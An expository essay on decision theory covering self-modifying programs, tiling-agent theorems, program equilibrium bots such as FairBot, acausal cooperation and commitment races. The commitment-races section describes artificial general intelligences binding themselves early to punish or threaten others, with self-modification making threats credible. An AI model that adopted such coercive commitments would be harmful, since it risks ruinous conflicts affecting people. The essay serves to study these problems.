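Soares and Fallenstein argue that such a program, if it could choose any decision rule, would turn itself into a program that forever does what would have been best according to the causal calculation made at the moment of rewriting. This successor takes one box if the prediction depends causally on the code as it stood after Monday's edit. If the predictor read the code on Sunday, the successor takes both boxes, because nothing done on Monday or later affects what the predictor read.

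| Predictor read the code on | CDT program that never edits itself | Successor written on Monday | FDT program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday | Both boxes, $11,000 | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 |
| Tuesday | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 | One box, $990,000 |

The table assumes that a predictor with Sunday's code can work out what the program will later become. Even if that predictor waited until Thursday to fill the boxes, the successor would still take both, because the choice depends on when the predictor got its information.

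The same reversal happens without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program about to play a game against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program edit itself to guarantee cooperation. After the copying, CDT recommends against the edit, because each copy treats the other's choice as independent of its own. The program's goal is the same throughout, but the causal facts it holds fixed have changed. According to Soares and Fallenstein, EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

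### A stable rule that still loses

The successor has no reason to edit itself again, because it judges further edits by Monday's calculation, and by that calculation it already follows the best rule. It is therefore reflectively consistent, but it can still do badly in problems that began before Monday.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with Retro Blackmail, a variant of their virus case. The virus still costs the program $150 million unless it pays $100 million. This time the blackmailer, a researcher, has a copy of the program's original source code, and the program can edit itself after he gets the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. If the program would now edit itself to refuse to pay, he can work this out from the original code and will not release the virus.

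Under CDT, the program declines the edit because it regards the researcher's copy as causally separate from itself. If the copy would adopt the edit, no blackmail will come, whatever the program does. If the copy would not adopt it, the blackmail will come, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A program that is certain the copy would not adopt the edit might pay $49 million to avoid being changed. The successor reasons the same way, as does an updateless version of CDT that chooses whole policies by their causal effects. To avoid the blackmail, the program has to treat its own choice and the copy's as one output, as FDT and UDT do.

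CDT's failure to be reflectively consistent therefore counts against it, but a rule that passes the test is not necessarily a good one. A program that placed no value on any edit would keep its rule however bad the rule was. A wish for self-improvement also does not always lead an agent towards UDT. Dai has noted that a CDT agent surrounded by UDT agents can do better by staying as it is.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

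Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals over time. In both cases, an earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. Demski and colleagues define this trust as not preferring to modify the later decision-maker in any of a specified range of ways. An agent's properties tile if its earlier stages trust its later ones in this way, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

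An agent usually knows more, or has thought for longer, by the time it acts, so its earlier stages cannot foresee every later act and check them one by one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean Principle, that a tiling result must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent's trust in its successor must come from general knowledge of how the successor makes decisions.

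Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem got in the way:

1. A parent program takes an action only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule.
3. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if PA proves the action safe.
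4. To approve the successor, it must also prove that if PA proves an action safe, then the action is safe, including for actions it cannot foresee.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this about an action only if it already proves that the action is safe.

So the parent can approve only actions that it could have checked for itself, which violates the Vingean Principle. This is called the Löbian obstacle. The parent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

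*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses ways around the obstacle. One is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. The paper also cites constructions of an endless series of agents. Each agent has a proof that justifies activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a fixed level.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed the obstacle for agents that maximise expected utility, but did not show that any such agent would trust itself. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, written before anyone had published a tiling theorem for UDT, calls the theory's reflective consistency "only a conjecture".

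### A theorem for whole policies

Demski and colleagues gave the first such theorems in March 2025, as mathematical sketches. They pair every self-modifying act with one that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, one robot rewires its circuits with a soldering iron, and another only pretends to. They also specify which of the agent's responses each modification changes.

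Any policy f then has an effective policy, eff(f), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying act with its twin, writes in the responses that the modification would have forced, and repeats this until no self-modification is left. If the policy is to edit the code on Monday so that the agent takes one box on Wednesday, the effective policy is to pretend to edit on Monday and take one box on Wednesday. Demski and colleagues assume that the procedure always ends in a single policy, which excludes endless loops of editing, and that every modification is certain to work.

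Their main assumption for UDT 1.1, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind is needed, because otherwise the world could simply punish agents for keeping their rule. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy f that includes a self-modification.
2. Since eff(f) includes none, it is its own effective policy. So f and eff(f) have the same effective policy.
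3. By Policy Fairness, E(U | F = f) = E(U | F = eff(f)).
4. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

On Monday, the CDT program could control Wednesday's choice only by editing its code. An agent following UDT 1.1 chooses its responses for both days together, so editing its code gives it no extra control. Under the theorem, the agent may still be indifferent between editing its code and keeping it, but in that case editing does not lower its expected utility.

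Policy Fairness excludes ordinary side effects of computation as well as malicious punishments. Soares and Fallenstein mention machines that may overheat when an action requires a lot of computation. An edit that let such a machine reach the same decisions with less computation would be valuable, although its outward behaviour would not change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) similarly assumes that an agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on its modifications, and also gives faster computation as an example of a beneficial edit. The UDT 1.1 theorem therefore does not show that an agent would refuse to exchange its rule for one that needs less computation when the amount of computation affects its outcomes.

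Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses all of the agent's responses in one calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. The Vingean Principle requires a result for agents that have not worked everything out in advance.

### Theorems for one response at a time

UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere, and it has the coordination problem shown by the two buttons. Demski and colleagues first exclude that problem with an assumption they call Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's actual response when judged alone. The two buttons violate the assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but green can look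 worse than red on each occasion.

Suppose that an agent following UDT 1.0 strictly preferred some self-modifying act. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the harmless twin must then look at least as good as the self-modifying act, which contradicts the strict preference. Demski and colleagues dislike this proof because the agent's trust in itself comes from what they call a "bold and unjustifiable" belief that its own decisions are good, rather than from knowledge of how it decides.

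Their third theorem replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five assumptions. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)

| Assumption | In plain words |
| --- | --- |
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification changes one response, to a different observation, and the new response is not itself a modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Making a modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and giving the forced response anyway. |
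| Faith in Joint Argmax | For any two observations, the agent expects at least as much from "I will give whatever second response belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair named explicitly. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will recommend. |

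The proof can be followed with the Monday edit, which is worth $990,000:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, pretending to edit on Monday and taking one box on Wednesday is also worth $990,000.
2. The best pair of responses for the two days, with no edit on Monday, is worth at least as much.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can replace the named response for Wednesday with "whatever belongs to the best pair" without lowering its expected payoff.
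4. By Action Coordination, that is the response UDT 1.0 will recommend on Wednesday.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will give that response, so supposing it changes nothing.
6. Some ordinary act on Monday is therefore worth at least $990,000, and the edit is no better.

The result respects the Vingean Principle because the agent never has to know that it will take one box on Wednesday. But Demski and colleagues think that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating the principle, because the agent must know how good its future act will be, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for such reasoning is not computationally feasible. They also call the restrictions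 on self-modification severe. They expect to relax these restrictions only partly, because an agent that learns from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

The theorem also depends heavily on Action Coordination. An agent that gives itself less than a one-in-three chance of pressing green on the other occasion violates it, because green is part of the best pair of choices but red looks better on its own. So the theorem still excludes the known case in which a UDT 1.0 agent would want to rewrite itself.

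Fine-Grained Fairness is open to a different objection. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter argues that UDT is probably not reflectively consistent, because the agent's earlier decision is not the same decision as its later one. The difference could matter if the agent has a distant twin who will face Wednesday's choice but has no chance to edit her code on Monday. The agent's deliberate choice on Wednesday is strong evidence of what the twin will do. Its decision on Monday to force that choice may be much weaker evidence, so the two decisions need not have the same expected utility. Fine-Grained Fairness requires that they do, so the theorem does not answer the objection.

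### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, reports a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he considers an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treated self-modifying acts as a separate class, with known effects that are certain to occur. In the new paper, the agent thinks that any act might disrupt its computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, which can damage itself while trying to do something else.

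*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed note, tries to weaken the assumption that Demski and colleagues found too strong. If that assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is off by at most ε, then a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε. This is easy to check because the proof uses the assumption only once. The note also claims that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but this depends on further conditions. In one version, the agent's responses to different observations must be probabilistically independent, which would exclude many cases in which an agent's choice on one occasion is evidence about its choice on another.

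Demski and colleagues want a tiling theorem for agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. They conjecture that logical induction, with additional coherence conditions, could provide one. Earlier work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for such agents but no tiling theorem. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor's page from a research training programme, describes a project on trust between agents that do update. The project models human inquiry and AI progress as two logical inductors to study when one should trust the other.

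### Values that refer to oneself

Dai raised a more basic difficulty in a 2023 list of open problems. Some values are indexical, meaning they refer to the person who holds them, as in "I want *me* to be comfortable". He argues that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids the problem only by assuming that agents have none.

The conflict can arise without a predictor when an agent is copied. Suppose two copies will replace a selfish agent tomorrow. Copy 1 will then be able to gain $10 at a cost of $100 to copy 2. Today the agent regards both copies as her future selves and cares about them equally, so she wants copy 1 to decline. Tomorrow copy 1 will know which copy it is, care only about itself and take the $10. The agent would therefore like to rewrite herself today so that copy 1 will care about copy 2 as well.

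UDT can't represent copy 1's preference, because its utility function does not mark anyone as "me". Both copies have the same utility function, so this conflict cannot arise. The tiling theorems make the same assumption, since they use one utility function for every observation. One could instead treat "I am copy 1" as an ordinary observation and have each copy follow the policy that looked best beforehand. Copy 1 would then decline, but it would be acting as though copy 2's money mattered as much as its own. That restores consistency by giving up selfish values, which Dai thinks humans do seem to have.

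A commenter replied that impartial values are not reflectively consistent either if the agent updates. This is right, because an agent who wants the world as a whole to go well may still want to bind herself before a counterfactual mugging. Choosing by the prior removes that motive without changing her values, but it does not do both for copy 1.

Another commenter thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and therefore irrational not to. She compares the copies to the successive selves of someone with hyperbolic discounting, who prefers a larger, later reward until a smaller one comes close. Such a person's present and future selves disagree about what to do, and the commenter thinks rational agents should settle both kinds of disagreement by negotiating with themselves. This is good advice for an agent that has not yet been copied. It is less useful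 to a copy that discovers its origin afterwards, when it has the $10 in front of it and no commitment to honour. Calling that copy irrational assumes that it should be consistent with the agent it came from.

One of Dai's critics also suggested giving priority to the original. Anyone unsure whether she is the original or a copy would act in the original's interests. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would pay if Omega makes its prediction by simulating her, because the simulation would be acting for the real person. If the original no longer existed, her successor would be whoever she would have named if she had foreseen the situation. The proposal may well be reflectively consistent, but a copy who knows she is a copy would have to put somebody else's interests before her own. The critic was unsure whether such values count as indexical, though he thought they could be selfish in the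 everyday sense. He also noted that Dai's argument seems to apply only to some kinds of indexical value. There may therefore be a kind that is both reflectively consistent and recognisably human, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

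## Agents that resemble or predict one another

Copies also raise the question of whether an agent should treat her copy's choice as fixed while she makes her own. This question would remain even if nobody had selfish values. If she should not treat the copy's choice as fixed, she may have reason to cooperate with the copy even though neither affects the other. This is often called acausal cooperation.

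### The twin in the next room

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares make the other player the agent's psychological twin, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The agent's payoffs are:

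| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT, she should defect, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. Under EDT, she should cooperate, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin will too. FDT also recommends cooperating, because both players compute the same function, so she must suppose that her twin's choice will match hers. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and only $1,000 if both defect.

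David Lewis showed in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma between twins is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Two-boxers will therefore defect, and they can say that each cooperator gave up $1,000. But Joyce's complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality is harder to make here, because there is no predictor and the payoffs depend only on what the two players do.

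### How alike the players must be

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even if they are not exact twins. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's version of the argument, in which a player reasons that the other is much like him and in the same situation, so they will reach the same answer, as two good students do with the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought that knowing the other player has similar abilities is enough to justify cooperating. Barasz and colleagues describe this claim as controversial, to say the least.

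How similar the agents must be for the argument to work depends on the payoffs. Let r be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice she makes. With the payoffs above, EDT favors cooperating when r exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Dai uses a game in which the temptation to defect is larger relative to the gains from cooperating. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. The expected value of cooperating is then 5r and that of defecting is r + 6(1 − r), so r must exceed 0.6 for EDT to favor cooperating.

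For FDT, let d be her credence that the other player's choice depends on the output of her function, and suppose that otherwise his choice stays the same whatever she does. In Dai's game, she gains 4 by cooperating if his choice depends on her function and loses 1 if it doesn't. The expected advantage of cooperating is 4d − (1 − d) = 5d − 1, so she should cooperate when d is above 0.2. In the game with the twin, d need only exceed 0.001.

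These thresholds are low, but nobody has a good way to estimate d. Two people who both favour cooperation may have reached that view by quite different reasoning. Dai hopes the choices of any two UDT agents would be closely linked even if their code were very different. Otherwise, he says, the claim that UDT agents cooperate would be false or of little practical use, since there is no reason to expect them all to have the same code. A commenter who discussed this with him expected small changes to one player's code or situation to end such cooperation.

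An agent cannot easily make itself different from the others, either. In an exchange with Dai in 2009, Yudkowsky considered a player who looks for an unusual reason to defect, hoping the others won't share it. If she can find the reason by thinking clearly, players like her can find it too.

### Reading the other player's program

Players who can read each other's code can see how alike they are. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore considered games between programs that exchange their code before playing, though he thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Preston McAfee and Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

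Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) developed the general theory. Each player submits a program, which is both a set of instructions and a file that the other program can read. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because if one player submitted a different program, the other player's CliqueBot would defect.

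Cooperation is one of many equilibria. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises Tennenholtz's theorem that, even in a game played once, an equilibrium can produce almost any payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure for herself. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as are pairs that divide the gains very unequally.

None of this requires FDT. A follower of CDT who expects her opponent to submit CliqueBot will submit it too, because her submission causes his program to cooperate. She is like the program that edits its code before the predictor reads it. FDT and CDT recommend different actions if she is already a running program and can no longer affect what her opponent has read.

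CliqueBot's cooperation is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to the code, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that both do this will simulate each other forever.

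### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems that they might just as well both defect, each for want of a proof. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate:

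1. Suppose PA proves that both programs cooperate.
2. PA then proves of each program that it cooperates.
3. Each program has the proof it needs about the other, so both cooperate.
4. So if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
5. PA can verify this reasoning from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate.

The programs cooperate because each needs a proof before it cooperates. Suppose instead that each of two programs defects only if it can prove the other will defect. The same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that they both defect.

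*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this proof to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. A player who swapped her FairBot for a program that defects would gain nothing, because the other FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and defect too.

FairBots cooperate with one another even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms. An unlimited search for proofs is impossible in practice, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks every proof up to a large enough fixed length gets the same result.

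FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would pay more and carry no risk. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and compare it to going out with a cold and infecting your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
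- PA, with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent will defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

The second proof needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
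| Exact copy of itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Itself, written differently | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. But no program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. They found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program, even among programs that decide by proofs like these.

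They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Real agents seldom have a perfectly reliable copy of each other's code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long. They add that extending the approach to other games leaves a bargaining problem. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious agreement for both programs to look for, but when several agreements would benefit both sides and each side prefers a different one, proof search does not select among them.

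### A few causal agents in a crowd

Dai's 2023 list of open problems includes a case in which UDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A large population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents. Everyone knows the proportions, but nobody can identify the CDT agents. The agents are paired at random, and each pair plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let s be the share of UDT agents, and take the payoffs 5, 1, 6 and 0 from Dai's earlier game. A UDT agent reasons that the other UDT agents will choose as she does and that the CDT agents will defect regardless. She therefore expects 5s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates if s is above 0.2. A CDT agent then defects and gets 6s + (1 − s) = 5s + 1, which is 1 more than a UDT agent gets.

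| Share of UDT agents | What they do | Their average | CDT agents' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | Cooperate | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 50% | Cooperate | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 10% | Defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A CDT agent in the first row would lose 1 by converting to UDT. A UDT agent has no reason to convert to CDT either, because she thinks that if she rewrote herself to defect, the other UDT agents would do the same and everyone would get 1. Dai argues that this removes one of the main arguments for UDT, that any agent would want to become more like it.

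His 2009 version targets timeless decision theory. Omega has two programs that follow this theory and cannot edit themselves. It asks you to design a third, and the first two read its code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play, without revealing which program each one faces. If you submit a CDT program, cooperating gives each of Omega's programs an expected payoff of 2.5 and defecting gives 1, so they cooperate and yours gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a program like Omega's, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. Submitting the CDT program is therefore better for you, even if you follow timeless decision theory yourself. If you had to play in person, you would want to rewrite yourself to follow CDT first.

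Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed reflective consistency only for fair problems, and that this problem is unfair because Omega's programs respond to how your program decides. This protects his claim, but other agents who can read code may well care how your program decides too.

One reply to the population case is that a small group gains by defecting, whatever decision theory it follows. Suppose two groups make up 95% and 5% of the population, and each picks one strategy for all its members and cares only about its own average payoff. The large group does best by cooperating, even if the small group defects. The small group then gets 5.75 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. These are the figures in the first row of the table, but here the groups don't differ in decision theory.

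Dai answered that the result does not reverse when the proportions do, because if 5% of the population follow UDT and 95% follow CDT, everyone defects and the minority gains nothing. He also denied that UDT agents care about their group, since they would exploit one another if they could do so without losing anything themselves. The commenter who had proposed the comparison admitted that he could not say exactly how caring about other cooperators differs from reasoning well about them.

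Another commenter argued that the advantage isn't specific to CDT. On this view, it always helps if others think their choices are linked to yours when you know they aren't, just as it helps to be able to cheat without being caught. Dai replied that nobody in his example is deceived, because everyone has accurate beliefs about how likely an opponent is to follow CDT. He is right, but the advantage still depends on concealment. If UDT agents could recognise CDT agents, they would defect against them, and a CDT agent would get 1 in every game, while a convert in the first row would average 4.80.

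Another suggestion was that a few UDT agents with a distinguishing mark could exploit the rest in the same way. Suppose 5% of the agents wake in red rooms and the rest in blue rooms, and they can't see their opponent's colour. Those in red rooms could defect and average 5.75, while the others cooperated and averaged 4.75. But an agent who chooses her policy before learning her colour expects only 4.80 from this, compared with 5 if everyone cooperates, so she cooperates even if she wakes in a red room. She would have reason to defect only if her prior already included the fact that she would be in one, so whether she cooperates depends on what counts as prior knowledge.

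Free-riding can persist in games with more than two players even when everyone can read everyone else's code. In a three-player game discussed on LessWrong, agents want as many children as possible. Cooperating gives each of the other two players three children, and defecting gives the defector two. If two followers of timeless decision theory meet a program that always defects, they do better by both cooperating, since each then gets three children instead of two, but the defector gets eight. Over many rounds, programs that cooperate only when both other players are copies of themselves take over the population. Defenders of the theory replied that its followers had still achieved their goal, which was to have many children, not to outnumber anyone. This reply answers the charge of irrationality, but it also means that evolution might not favour agents who follow the theory.

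### Commitment races

In the 2009 exchange, Yudkowsky also wondered whether Omega's two programs might refuse to cooperate with a CDT program, to deter the designer from submitting one. The designer might ignore the threat and submit it anyway. Each side would like the other to treat its policy as fixed and adapt to it. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first an open problem.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead to disaster. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

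Suppose both drivers get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. One driver thinks there is a probability q that the other has already committed to going straight. If he hasn't, he will see her commitment and swerve, so her expected payoff from committing is (1 − q) − 10q. Her expected payoff from waiting is −q, since she swerves if he has committed and both swerve if he hasn't. She should commit if q is below 0.1. If both drivers start with q = 0.05, both commit and each gets −10.

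Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean before learning about the other agent's commitments, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. An agent can learn about these commitments by reasoning or simulation as well as by observation. More thought would help her avoid foolish commitments, but it might also reveal a threat that she would then give in to. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while she still knows little.

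His main example involves two artificial general intelligences that commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical definition of a fair bargain. Suppose that Ann and Bob can share $100 but Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each could have hoped for, which gives Ann $66.67 and Bob $33.33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their demands total $116.67, and each is committed to punishing the other for demanding too much.

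One objection is that damaging threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that a program can bind itself by changing its own code, which makes its threats more credible than a person's, and that people do fight ruinous conflicts, especially where there is no government. He was not certain the problem was serious. He also says that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is glad he had no way to bind himself.

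An updateless agent has one less reason to bind herself, because she already follows the policy that was best by her prior. But updatelessness does not end the race to commit. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which agents have reason to do as early as possible. Martín Soto, who has studied updatelessness with Demski, argues that an updateless agent must still decide which of her later acts should depend on what she learns. If she plans to swerve on learning that the other driver has committed, she avoids a crash but gives him a reason to commit. If she plans to go straight whatever she learns, nobody can exploit her, but she crashes into anyone with the same plan. The better policy depends on her prior, and two drivers who start with q = 0.05 can both follow UDT perfectly and crash.

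Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He said that such an agent reacts to news as her earlier self would have wanted, so learning something should not harm her unless somebody punishes her for knowing it. Soto agreed that she need not avoid learning, but he worries about the earlier choice of policy. He knows of no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would begin with priors that lead to compatible policies.

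Several proposals aim to limit the damage. One protocol makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party can confirm or withdraw its own based on what the others have done. Kokotajlo later suggested that agents could put off thinking about one another's threats until they have a better theory of bargaining. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent should not simulate its opponent before committing. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in this argument, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating.

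### Haggling by learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, has sketched an answer to both Dai's case and commitment races. Her agents are infra-Bayesian: their hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified, and they judge a plan by the expected utility it guarantees. Each agent starts with its most optimistic hypothesis and tries for the best possible payoff. If that fails, it gradually lowers its demands. When a group of agents reaches a set of payoffs that it can guarantee for its members, the group settles on it and the remaining agents keep bargaining.

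In Dai's three-player game, all three haggling agents cooperate if they have the same prior. With different priors, two may cooperate while the third defects. A CDT agent could therefore, without losing anything, become a haggler that still defects, so the game would no longer provide an example of an agent with good reason not to convert. Kosoy does not think any theory could single out one outcome for every game. In Chicken, any sensible agent will swerve to avoid a rock in the road. If an ideal theory treated two of its followers alike, the rock would do better against a follower than another follower would.

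Kosoy's proposal was unpublished when she described it in 2023, and she withdrew some of her claims during the discussion. Hagglers do not always reach an efficient outcome, so another outcome could be better for one agent and no worse for the rest. She had not worked out what happens when a haggler plays Chicken against a CDT agent. In Chicken, an agent that lowers its demands slowly tends to do better against one that lowers them quickly. If agents can choose how fast to lower their demands, that choice is itself a game much like Chicken. Kosoy still expects two identical hagglers to settle it peacefully when mutual swerving is better for both than tossing a coin.

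Dai was not persuaded that the approach was close to a solution and asked how an agent should choose the prior that determines how it bargains. Kosoy answered that the choice is partly subjective, because every prior works well in some possible worlds and badly in others. Dai had already said he would find such an answer unsatisfying.

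## Which prior an updateless agent should act on

Two people who disagree about a coin usually come to agree if they watch enough tosses. Suppose one starts with a credence of 0.95 that the next toss will land heads and the other with a credence of 0.05, each held as firmly as if it were based on twenty tosses. After 1,000 more tosses, half of them heads, their credences are 0.509 and 0.491. If both are updateful, their starting credences hardly matter any more.

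Under UDT, the original prior can matter permanently. In version B of the biased-coin mugging, Omega shows the agent demonstration tosses, but rewards her according to what she would do across all the demonstrations she might have seen. UDT then recommends paying only if her original credence in heads was below 10/11. After the 1,000 tosses, both people think the coin is almost fair, but the first still refuses to pay Omega and the second still pays.

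### A mistake that experience does not correct

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth argues from this difference against updateless choice:

1. Consistency is a good standard for beliefs that experience will go on correcting, because reasonable priors tend to reach agreement in practice.
2. An updateless agent keeps judging its policies by its early beliefs.
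3. If those beliefs are badly mistaken, the policy that looks best by them may be a bad one.
4. Nothing the agent learns later gives it a reason to choose a different policy.
5. So an updateless agent can be perfectly consistent and follow a bad policy for ever.

Step 1 has exceptions, as Wyeth recognises. Someone who is sure a bridge will collapse never crosses it, so they never find out that it is safe. But an updateful agent usually has a chance to recover from a bad prior.

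Step 4 needs a qualification, because a follower of UDT often acts just as someone who updates would, as with the urn. Her early beliefs cause a problem only where they imply that what she does in one situation affects her payoff in another. How serious Wyeth's argument is therefore depends on how often a realistic prior contains such links.

Demski thinks the prior would contain many such possibilities. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he imagines an agent whose prior gives some probability to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere, so, like No-mega, they give her a reason to refuse Omega. If a policy of paying Omega is worth $45 on Earth and her prior gives Lizard World one chance in a thousand, UDT recommends refusing whenever the lizards' reward is more than $44,955. It still recommends refusing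 after she has lived on Earth for decades and knows she will never meet a lizard.

One could give the agent a prior without lizards, but it needs a broad one to learn what sort of world it is in. Demski mentions the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favours the simpler ones. Many of these hypotheses describe worlds as strange as the one with the lizards. People who say that UDT recommends paying Omega assume that nothing else in the prior outweighs Omega's offer, which Demski considers a large assumption.

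In Demski's essay, an imaginary defender of UDT argues that the agent departs from the locally best act only when it has a good reason to. Demski responds that a reason according to the prior is not necessarily a good reason. The defender then says that an agent must trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give. This is true of beliefs the agent can write down in full. But Alice can expect Bob's beliefs, or her own beliefs next year, to be more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they are.

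### How far back to go

A follower of UDT does what she would have committed to at some earlier time. Wyeth discussed the theory for a week with many of its supporters and found that they disagreed about what that time should be. He thinks the original view was "as early as possible", even before the agent existed, because somebody may have studied the agent's design when deciding whether to create it.

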